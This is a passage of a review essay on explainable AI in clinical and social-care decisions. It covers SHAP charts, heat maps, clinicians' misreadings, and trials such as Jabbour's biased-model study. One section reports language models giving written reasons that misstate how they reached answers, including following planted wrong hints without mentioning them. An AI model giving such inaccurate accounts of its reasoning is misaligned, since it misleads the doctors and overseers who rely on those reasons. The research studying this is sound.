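The clinicians also could not know which list was more faithful to the model. One senior doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth", and 12 of the 14 said that agreement with their own thinking builds trust. But a list can fit a doctor's view of the patient and still misdescribe the model. The researchers themselves judged the lists by the vital sign that set off the alarm, which is a fact about the patient, and the model may have predicted the alarm hours earlier from something else.

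### Reasons written by language models

A language model such as ChatGPT can write out its reasons in sentences, which a doctor will find much easier to read than bars. But the model produces this text in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the text may not describe the computation behind the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that it combined a rough estimate of the sum with remembered patterns, but when asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

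Barez and colleagues think written reasons are useful for communication and monitoring but need checking before anyone treats them as an account of how the model reached its answer. Many researchers skip this check. Of 35 recent papers on medical AI that used written reasoning, 14 made claims that depended on that reasoning matching what the model did.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from a medical exam. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the words in the question that each reason was based on. When the researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models with 150 questions, and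 found that 23% of the medical concepts the models cited affected the answer.

These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, a model could use all three and still answer "pneumonia" without any one of them. Removing one clue at a time would then suggest that none mattered. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their method gives only a lower bound. Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less often when the answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%), and they suspect the models were using shortcuts. But a well-supported answer should survive the loss of one clue, and the share was also lowest on the easiest questions.

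In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two models almost never did. A referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis might have a similar effect, and a doctor reading the model's explanation would usually not learn that the letter had influenced the answer. However, the models didn't start to favour option B when it was the correct answer to every example question, a kind of pattern that had biased older models.

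Models vary widely in how often they admit to using a hint. In tests from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models whose weights are public and found rates from 40% to 90%. A keyword count found the hint in about 88% of the reasoning the models wrote before answering but in only 29% of their answers, so a doctor who sees only the answer would miss most of the admissions.

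*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that a model can mention a hint that didn't affect its answer. This is a fair criticism of using hints to score faithfulness in general, but a doctor who wants to know whether an answer came from the patient's symptoms or from someone else's guess needs the reasoning to mention the guess.

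The best evidence in favour of written reasons comes from a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions of people and asked, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then had to predict the answer for a second person who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. They measured the gain as a share of the errors that were there to fix:

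gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised the observers' accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain would be 25%, because it would remove a quarter of their errors. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to their own workings. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

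The results are compatible because written reasons contain real information about how a model behaves but can still leave out what decided a particular answer. The observers were language models, so the gains for a hurried doctor could be smaller. The developers have since replaced most of these models, and the rates may differ in the new ones.

### What a display can claim, and how to test it

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method for calculating contributions makes assumptions, and that anyone who publishes the results should state them. Few professionals would read a list of assumptions, but a designer can put the important one into the caption. SHAP can support the caption "Compared with the average report last year, this score is higher mainly because of four earlier referrals" if the designer has chosen the comparison group carefully. It can't support "Four referrals put this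 child at risk", because that is a claim about the child rather than the score.

Each kind of claim needs its own test, which the maker can run before anyone uses the display:

| What the screen claims | How the maker can test it |
|---|---|
| These factors account for most of the difference from average | Remove them and compare the effect with removing random factors. Repeat with other comparison groups. |
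| The score would be lower if this factor changed | Run the model on this case with the factor changed. |
| The model relied on this part of the image | Scramble the weights and see whether the map changes. Cover the area and see whether the output falls. |
| The model chose this answer for these reasons | Remove the stated facts, singly and together. Add a misleading hint and see whether the reasons mention it. |

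All of these tests involve changing something and running the model again. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) explains why a panel of doctors reading the explanations can't replace these tests. The doctors can check whether the stated reasons are medically correct and complete, but a model can state good reasons that didn't affect its answer.

For an additive model or a points score, the maker only has to confirm that the software displays the numbers correctly. For a black box, the maker should run the tests on the agency's own cases and repeat them after every retraining. If the top factor changes whenever the comparison group does, the display shouldn't rank the factors.

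## Whether professionals read the pictures correctly

A bar chart can describe a model accurately and still mislead a doctor who misunderstands what the bars represent. Most researchers check for this by asking people whether they understood the chart. A few have tested people with questions that have right and wrong answers, and people often do worse on these than their ratings of their own understanding suggest.

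### What clinicians say they understand

Brown and colleagues showed 39 American doctors and nurses five invented patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, participants ranked the five factors they thought mattered most. They then saw three explanations in random order (factor contributions, a counterfactual and a rule) and could change their ranking after each one. They also rated several statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

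| Average per explanation | Contributions | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Factors moved in the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Contributions were rated highest on every measure, but still below +1 ("I agree somewhat"). When participants looked back over all five cases at the end, the differences in trust and understanding between the three types could have been due to chance.

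Nobody tested whether the clinicians had read the explanations correctly, and the contributions were harder to interpret than they looked. In one example, the oxygen a patient was receiving 26 hours after admission had a contribution of 4.5, meaning that it raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average reading did. Zero on this scale means an average effect, not no effect. A nurse who didn't know this could still agree that she understood the chart. The ratings also partly reflected attitude, since people who already trusted such models found the explanations easier to understand.

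Brown and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may not match objective measures. Other medical research has the same gap. The systematic review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that none of the studies using explanations had thoroughly checked them with clinicians.

### The longest bar and what its length means

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 69 medical students understood explanations of QCancer, a formula that gives British family doctors an estimate of a patient's risk of cancer. One invented patient was a 65-year-old woman who smoked and had indigestion, trouble swallowing and loss of appetite. QCancer estimated her risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet at 31.9%.

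Some of the explanations used SHAP. Others used a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which changes one factor at a time to the value of a healthy 40-year-old and notes how far the risk falls. For this patient it gave:

| Factor | Percentage shown | Risk if only this factor changed |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | 30.8 | 1.1% |
| Aged 65 | 28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | 22.1 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoker | 17.7 | 14.2% |
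| Loss of appetite | 11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index of 30.6 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

Most students could find the main factor. Each saw four explanations, and 86% of the students named the top factor correctly in at least three of them. The researchers then asked what a factor's percentage meant and offered four answers:

- the change in predicted risk if the factor took the healthy person's value (correct for the simpler method)
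- an indication of the factor's importance compared with the healthy value, based on different combinations of the other factors (correct for SHAP)
- the portion of the predicted risk associated with the factor
- the average predicted risk for patients with this value of the factor

The third answer treats the bars as parts of a whole, but in the table above the bars' lengths add up to 108, while the whole is only 31.9. The fourth answer turns a statement about one patient's score into a statistic about other patients.

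With SHAP, the students had an estimated 24% chance of choosing the right answer, compared with 25% from guessing. With the simpler method, they had about a 39% chance. These estimates are rough (the SHAP figure could plausibly be from 11% to 47%), and the difference between the methods could be chance. But the question came right after a page that showed the chart and explained the percentages in almost the same words as the correct answer. The students still rated their understanding of the SHAP charts at 6.2 out of 10.

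The test was a little harsh on the students. SHAP contributions add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the healthy person's. The healthy person's risk is close to zero here, so that difference is almost equal to the patient's risk, and a student who chose "portion of the predicted risk" for a SHAP chart was nearly right. Rago and colleagues accept that the question may have been too difficult.

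How much a misreading matters depends on what the professional wants from the chart. To notice that "earlier referrals: 0" conflicts with a family's long record, a screener only has to read the value. Finding the main reason for a score requires only the order of the bars, which most students read correctly. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of professionals' views, found that hospital staff wanted to understand the output and had no interest in the model, so knowing the main reason may be enough for them. But a screener who wants to avoid counting four referrals twice has to know how much of the score they account for, which requires understanding what the length of a bar means.

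### Data scientists misread the charts too

Even people who build models for a living struggle with unfamiliar charts. In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists and others with machine learning experience for *Interpreting Interpretability*. Each participant examined a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Some saw SHAP charts of a black-box model, and the rest saw the curves and bars of an additive model. All could consult a tutorial.

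The researchers asked participants what the score on a single-case chart represented. Only 5.6% described it accurately, and another 16.4% got it partly right. Almost a quarter just repeated the axis label. More than half did not understand it, and often thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income group.

People who used the additive model answered more questions about their charts correctly, and with less mental effort, than people who used SHAP. This supports Rudin's preference for models that need no second method to explain them. But the charts did not make people very critical. For about half the participants, the researchers had swapped the factors' names so that the least important appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they found the explanations about as reasonable as everyone else did, and few people in any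 group voiced suspicion about the data or the charts.

Kaur and colleagues had also watched 11 data scientists work with a dataset that contained planted faults. One fault gave a tenth of the high earners a false age of 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Only four of the 11 expressed any doubt about it. One, who was using the additive model, said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The curves are supposed to expose this kind of oddity, as they did with asthma in the pneumonia model. Rich Caruana, who led the pneumonia work, was also one of the researchers on this study. A hospital's own team would have more time and would know its data better, but the case for additive models still depends on the people who approve a model noticing such oddities.

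In the survey, participants who were more confident in their understanding also read the charts more accurately (correlation 0.49). More experienced participants also read them more accurately, and were less willing to put the model into use. Kaur (2024) notes that several later studies of practitioners and lay users have also found people misusing such tools and trusting them too much.

### Predicting what the model will do

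Forward simulation tests whether a person can predict the model's output. A person might learn to do this from a bar in a chart without being able to say what the bar represents.

Baer and colleagues designed a task in which outside knowledge would not help. They showed 200 British and American graduates a series of jagged lines, each with one stretch highlighted like a heat map. A simulated AI put a line in class A if it had a certain peak and in class B if it had a valley instead. The highlight showed the position of the peak or valley but not which of the two it was. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that it only partly covered the peak or valley.

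| Overlap of highlight with peak or valley | Correct predictions | Participants who named the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people shown a highlight that was 70% right had learned almost nothing. The gap between the top two groups could be due to chance.

Even a perfect highlight helped only some people. In that group, 23 of the 51 predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, while many of the others scored close to chance. When asked what pattern the AI was using, nine of the 23 described a wrong one and two described none. These 11 may have picked up a habit that worked without understanding why, or been unable to put the pattern into words.

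Participants' sense that they understood the AI fell much less than their performance did. When the highlight was perfect, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 37% when it was 55% right. Their ratings correlated with performance only when the highlight was perfect, and then only weakly to moderately. This makes the ratings from Brown and colleagues' clinicians harder to interpret, because how well such a rating reflects understanding seems to depend on whether the explanation was faithful, which the person giving the rating can't see.

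Doctors don't normally work with meaningless lines. A cardiologist knows which part of a heart trace matters, so she might reject a highlight in the wrong place, or she might think of a medical reason for it. The experiment was designed to exclude such knowledge, so it can't show which is more likely.

Contribution charts did better in *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026). The researchers recruited 335 members of the public to predict a model's answers about wines, forests or people's incomes from five factors. One group saw only the factors. Another also saw how important each factor was, but not which answer it favoured. A third saw full contributions, with bars pointing towards one answer or the other. The third group generally predicted the model's answers significantly better than the first. People who had practised with either kind of explanation also did better after the charts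 were taken away, so they had learned something about the model.

While the bars were visible, the task was partly arithmetic, because people could get the answer by roughly adding them up. Earlier interviews with 20 students had shown people doing this, and one explained that there was "more blue influence". The results without the charts are therefore better evidence of understanding. But the researchers had excluded another 165 people, a third of everyone who tried, for failing a basic comprehension check, and an agency can't exclude that share of its screeners.

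Leaving out the direction of the bars also caused mistakes. Some students ignored the factors' values and looked for patterns in the importance scores alone, such as "if vinegar taint matters more than alcohol, it's type 1". Others found the scores confusing and stopped using them. Everyone who saw bars with a direction ended up adding them together. A heat map that shows only which parts of an image the model used has the same weakness as bars without direction.

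### Conclusions the chart doesn't support

A reader can also understand everything in a chart and then draw a conclusion it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 members of the British public on four explanations of models that predicted the risk of disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and insulin. The models were simple and the explanations described them accurately, so any mistakes came from the readers. For each explanation, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether one statement was true but gave no information about the other.

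| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled |
|---|---|
| Map of the output as two factors vary | 85% |
| Ranking of factors across all cases | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The whole model, as an equation or a decision tree | 50% |

On the other statement, people did best with the counterfactual, but even then only 39% recognized that they couldn't tell whether it was true. One statement said that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. Participants had only a ranking of the factors, which shows how much each one matters but not whether it raises or lowers the risk. With the map, people tended to assume that its two factors were the most important, but the researchers had picked them at random.

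Participants found the map and the ranking easiest to understand, but these misled more of them than the counterfactual did. With the ranking, people who drew an unjustified conclusion were more confident than those who realised they couldn't draw one. A designer who tests only whether people understand what a chart shows would choose the map without finding out that it misleads them.

The low score for the whole model is a problem for people who want models simple enough to show in full. The decision tree used only three factors and the equation seven, yet half of the answers about what they plainly showed were wrong. However, the participants didn't have to act on their answers, and they had only a few minutes with an equation, whereas a doctor may have used a familiar points score for years.

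Professionals might do somewhat better, since more educated participants did better on both kinds of statement. But almost two-thirds of the sample already had a degree. A technical background helped people read what an explanation showed, but made no clear difference to whether they noticed what it left out.

### Taking a contribution for a cause

Professionals could change how they treat someone because they assume, without evidence, that whatever raises the score also causes the bad outcome. The HIV clinician made this assumption when planning to fix transport first. A participant in *EUCA* (2021), a study of how lay people use explanations, reasoned the same way about health, saying "you could target the biggest factors".

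The cancer patient's list shows why this fails. It uses the same kind of bar for her difficulty swallowing, her age and her smoking. Without the difficulty swallowing, her predicted risk would drop from 31.9% to 1.1%, but the difficulty is a possible sign of a tumour, and a treatment that eased it would not remove any tumour. Nobody can change her age. Smoking does cause this kind of cancer, but the 17.7 compares her with someone who doesn't smoke, and stopping today would not make her equivalent to that person.

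A doctor would see this at once because she knows how the disease works. A child protection worker has much less to go on when the list includes "parent has a court record". The record might reflect violence at home, poverty, or a neighbourhood with more police, and these require different kinds of help.

Counterfactuals may make people even more likely to mistake a model's factors for causes, because people ordinarily use sentences like "if this had been different, that wouldn't have happened" to talk about causes. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) cites evidence that counterfactuals do lead people to make this mistake.

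Researchers make related mistakes in published papers. Sarpong and Commey list examples, including the claims that raising a factor by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of the factor's contribution, and that a factor with a larger contribution matters more in the real world. Reading contributions as causes requires a separate, correct account of what causes what, which an agency with only its own records usually lacks.

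### Training, plain words, shorter lists and interaction

Written instructions have not worked well for the medical students, who had a description of the percentages on the same page as the chart, or for the data scientists, who had tutorials. Explanations from a person who can answer questions may work better. Several of the German clinicians interviewed by Haas and colleagues were confused by the units on a SHAP chart until they heard a short explanation. Most then called the chart intuitive, but nobody tested whether they read it correctly. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a hospital that gave its nurses an hour's training on SHAP explanations of their rotas. Afterwards, 82 of 156 looked at the explanations regularly, and those who used them more were more satisfied, but nobody checked how they interpreted them.

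Practice with feedback looks more promising. The training that worked for Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants included ten practice cases with answers. Baer and colleagues' participants, when given a perfect highlight, were doing better than chance after seven cases. No study here compared practice directly against instructions or tested it on professionals. A county could test it cheaply by having screeners look at the bars for old reports and guess each score before seeing it.

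Many people like words better than charts. Among the 94 members of the public whom Rago and colleagues also tested, the simpler method scored 6.6 out of 10 for understanding when written as sentences and 5.5 as a chart. The medical students rated the two formats about the same. Both groups rated the sentences above the SHAP charts, but those differed in method as well as format. The researchers didn't test a written version of SHAP because they couldn't think of one that was both true to the method and easy to follow.

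Clinicians also rated text highly in two small studies. *CHiRPE* (2026) asked five clinicians how well different explanations matched their own way of understanding a patient's symptoms. On a seven-point scale, charts of individual words scored 2.0, bars for symptoms 4.2, and a graph with a short narrative 6.0. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) added text from a language model to SHAP charts, which raised lay people's average rating for clarity from 1.55 to 3.28 and doctors' from 3.25 to 4.2. Both studies again report ratings, and clearer text could worsen the problem that Xuan and colleagues found. A sentence such as "Smoking raised this patient's risk" is easier to read than a bar, but it is also easier to mistake for a statement about the patient's body when it describes a formula.

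Clinicians also want shorter lists. Of Brown and colleagues' 39 participants, 30 preferred to see only the top few contributions. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a model's weights, two weights were much easier to learn from than eight, but the model with two weights was itself smaller. Shortening the display of a large model hides part of the calculation. If the ten visible bars add 6 points to a child's score and the hidden ones subtract 8, the score is below average, but the list makes it look above average. One more bar for "all other factors" would prevent that. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also found that readers simulated in software predicted the model better with more factors, as long as the bars showed a direction. They offer this as a hypothesis to test on people.

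There is even less evidence on letting professionals question the model. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared a chat assistant with an ordinary dashboard, but only five of its ten participants, a mix of health workers and students, remained after quality checks. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) built an interactive display that puts several explanations of one model side by side so that users can see where they disagree. Three specialists tried it and found it useful for avoiding too much trust in a prediction. The one specialist with no background in explanation methods found it harder to connect the different explanations, and nearly all doctors, social workers and police officers lack that background too.

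## Whether explanations improve medical decisions

Doctors who see a model's prediction with an explanation often make better diagnoses than doctors who see neither, but the prediction alone may account for all of the improvement. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare doctors who see both with doctors who see only the prediction. They also have to separate cases where the model was right from cases where it was wrong, because opposite effects in the two groups can cancel out in an average.

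Suppose a group of doctors diagnoses 100 patients with the help of a model that is right about 80 of them. These invented figures show how many patients the doctors diagnose correctly:

| What the doctors see | Model right (80 patients) | Model wrong (20 patients) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Prediction | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Prediction and explanation | 74 | 4 | 78 |

The prediction accounts for all eight extra correct diagnoses in the bottom row, so comparing that row only with the top one would wrongly credit the explanation. The explanation only made the doctors follow the model more often, which helped four patients and harmed four others. With a model that was right half the time, the same explanation would do more harm than good. An explanation that helped doctors judge the model would raise the figure for the 20 patients without lowering that for the 80.

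### A trial with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan made this comparison in a randomised trial that the medical journal JAMA published in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They reviewed the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two patients without a model's help and were right 73% of the time.

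Each participant then judged six more patients with a model's ratings. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps as well and 231 to see only the ratings. The ratings for three of the six patients came from a deliberately biased model. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

The heat maps showed this bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces the X-ray of a patient who did not have pneumonia. The heat map highlights areas outside the lungs, on signs of age such as bone density. A doctor who understood the map had a good reason to ignore the model's rating, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway.

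| Change in accuracy from 73% | Ratings only | Ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps restored about two of the 11 lost points. That could be chance, since their true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, but they almost certainly didn't restore all 11. With the sound model, the gain was 1.5 points larger when participants saw heat maps, but the plausible ranges for the two gains overlap widely.

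This matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. The trial gave clinicians a fairly easy fault to find, since a model that uses bones to diagnose a lung disease is plainly wrong. Many real faults would be harder to see on a heat map. But each participant saw only three biased ratings and had little chance to learn how the model tended to behave.

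One reason the maps failed may be that doctors don't examine an explanation more closely when they need it most. Nagendran and colleagues tracked the eyes of intensive-care doctors who were receiving advice from a model. The doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, according to a review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

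Predictions also change few decisions, which leaves little for an explanation to improve. In an experiment by Palfi and colleagues, British family doctors saw estimates of a patient's cancer risk from a formula called QCancer. In 26% of cases, the estimate changed how inclined the doctor was to refer the patient, but it reversed the decision in only 3% of cases.

### Doctors and lay people diagnosing skin diseases

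Explanations did better in an experiment on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with a model's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and of other lesions they recognised, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The difference is small but unlikely to be chance, and it was unrelated to the dermatologists' experience.

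An earlier system of this type explained its predictions in words and marked regions of the image. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted it more than a model without explanations and were more confident in their own diagnoses. The 2.8-point gain in the later experiment is better evidence of usefulness than ratings of trust and confidence. But the gain is an average across the model's correct and incorrect predictions, so it doesn't show whether the dermatologists became better at catching the model's errors.

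*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of explanations from the effect of the prediction itself. The study, by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In both of its experiments, all participants saw a model's prediction and its confidence. Some saw only these, while others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can take in images.

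In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that the model was right about ten. Without the model, participants were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with it:

| Shown with the prediction | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
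|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the model was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written reasons had the largest effect in both directions, and their net effect was positive only because the model was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, written reasons would be worth adding only for a model that was right more than about 58% of the time. People trusted the written reasons even when dermatologists had rated them as poor.

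The other experiment gave 153 primary care doctors a much harder task. They saw only a photograph and had to type in up to three possible diagnoses. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with written reasons raised it by 17.7.

Zewe reports in MIT's account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. On average they did, but the gap of 8.1 points could easily be chance. With fewer than 40 doctors for each type of display, a gap at least that large would turn up in about a quarter of such experiments even if written reasons made no difference. The experiment therefore found no visible gain in accuracy from written reasons, but it doesn't show that they make doctors less accurate.

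Wrong predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, because a doctor can check a suggestion against what she knows. It may also be partly because the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time without the model, which left little room for their accuracy to fall. Each saw about two or three cases with a wrong prediction, so at that rate the whole group would have got only about 44 of those cases right without the model. The public started at almost 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. Still, 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the model more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong, which supports the idea that expertise gives some protection.

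The written reasons did help doctors in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better (the correlation was 0.49 with the reasons and 0.08 without the model). This could be useful in a clinic, since a doctor who can tell when she might be wrong can ask a dermatologist.

The researchers also had half of the participants give their own answer before seeing the model's, while the other half saw the model's answer first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. But when doctors saw the model's answer first, with written reasons, the share classed as deferential rose by 19 points. The researchers counted a doctor as deferential if she got every case wrong that the model got wrong. That measure is rough, because a doctor who doesn't recognise a rare disease will get it wrong with or without the model. The researchers recommend asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first.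 That seems sensible and takes little effort, but this experiment doesn't show that it makes them more accurate.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Written reasons look more useful in a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. Some radiologists worked without a language model. The others received GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

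| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without it | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's stated reasons were correct.)

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures don't support this well. When both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis.

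The difference was larger when GPT-4 had reached the right diagnosis for the wrong reasons. Radiologists followed its diagnosis in 94% of those cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 81% with the plain format. If they had been checking the reasoning carefully, its flaws should have made them more hesitant. It seems more likely that they found the longer argument more persuasive, which helped because the diagnosis happened to be right.

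GPT-4 also got one more case in 20 right when the researchers asked it to reason step by step than it did in the plain format. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time, so the extra correct diagnosis could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and reasons were correct, the step-by-step format kept its advantage. When they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% without it, and the difference was no longer significant. They point out that this second check leaves out the cases where the answer's format could matter most. When they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics, those who saw the reasoning still did clearly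 better than those who worked without GPT-4, but their lead over those who saw the plain format was no longer significant.

Answers in the plain format averaged 63 words and sometimes gave a brief reason for the diagnosis or repeated the case description, so the experiment partly compared short reasons with long ones.

The ranked list, which did badly, resembles Miller's proposal to show evidence for several diagnoses rather than recommend one. Unlike his proposal, it did recommend one, because GPT-4 put the likeliest diagnosis first and, in the researchers' printed example, described it as the best fit. The researchers suggest another problem, that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

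On its own, GPT-4 was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists. Much stronger models have since replaced it. As models improve, doctors gain more from following them and encounter fewer errors, but may also find it harder to stay alert for those that remain.

### Why the same explanation helps some clinicians and not others

An average effect near zero can mean that an explanation did nothing, or that it helped some people and harmed others. The average rose in the melanoma experiment, but *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 20 dermatologists got worse with explanations, while 34 improved and 22 stayed the same.

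Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied this variation in detail in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and one junior obstetrician in Britain estimated the age of pregnancies in days from ultrasound images. They assessed 65 images without help, then 65 with a model's estimate, and then 65 with the model's estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of the image beside similar parts of images from the model's training data, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like a 30-week fetus she has seen before.

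The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. The last drop could be due to chance, or to practice, since the explanation always came last. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimate.

To measure how far advice moves someone, researchers often use the weight of advice:

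weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220, and she settles on 215, she has moved 15 of the 20 days towards the model, so the weight is 0.75. The weight is 0 if she ignores the model and 1 if she adopts its answer. In this study, the average weight was 0.65 with the model's estimate alone and 0.71 with the explanation, which is not a significant change.

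Individual clinicians changed much more than the averages did. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time in both stages. Some made larger errors with explanations than without them. The researchers found no factor, such as age, experience or opinions about AI, that predicted who would benefit.

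Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose errors had fallen (a correlation of −0.74 between their ratings and the change in error). This suggests that they could tell when an explanation was helping them. In intensive care, however, Nagendran and colleagues found no relation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. The results don't strictly conflict, because an explanation can influence a decision without improving it, and ten people are too few to settle the matter.

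Nicolson and colleagues also proposed a direct measure of appropriate reliance. They counted a clinician as relying appropriately if she used the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than her own, or kept her own when the model's was further away. Clinicians relied appropriately 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could again be due to chance. Their confidence rose slightly, but their trust in the model didn't. By the end of the study, they were less comfortable with the idea of using such a model at work than at the start.

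### When researchers measure acceptance

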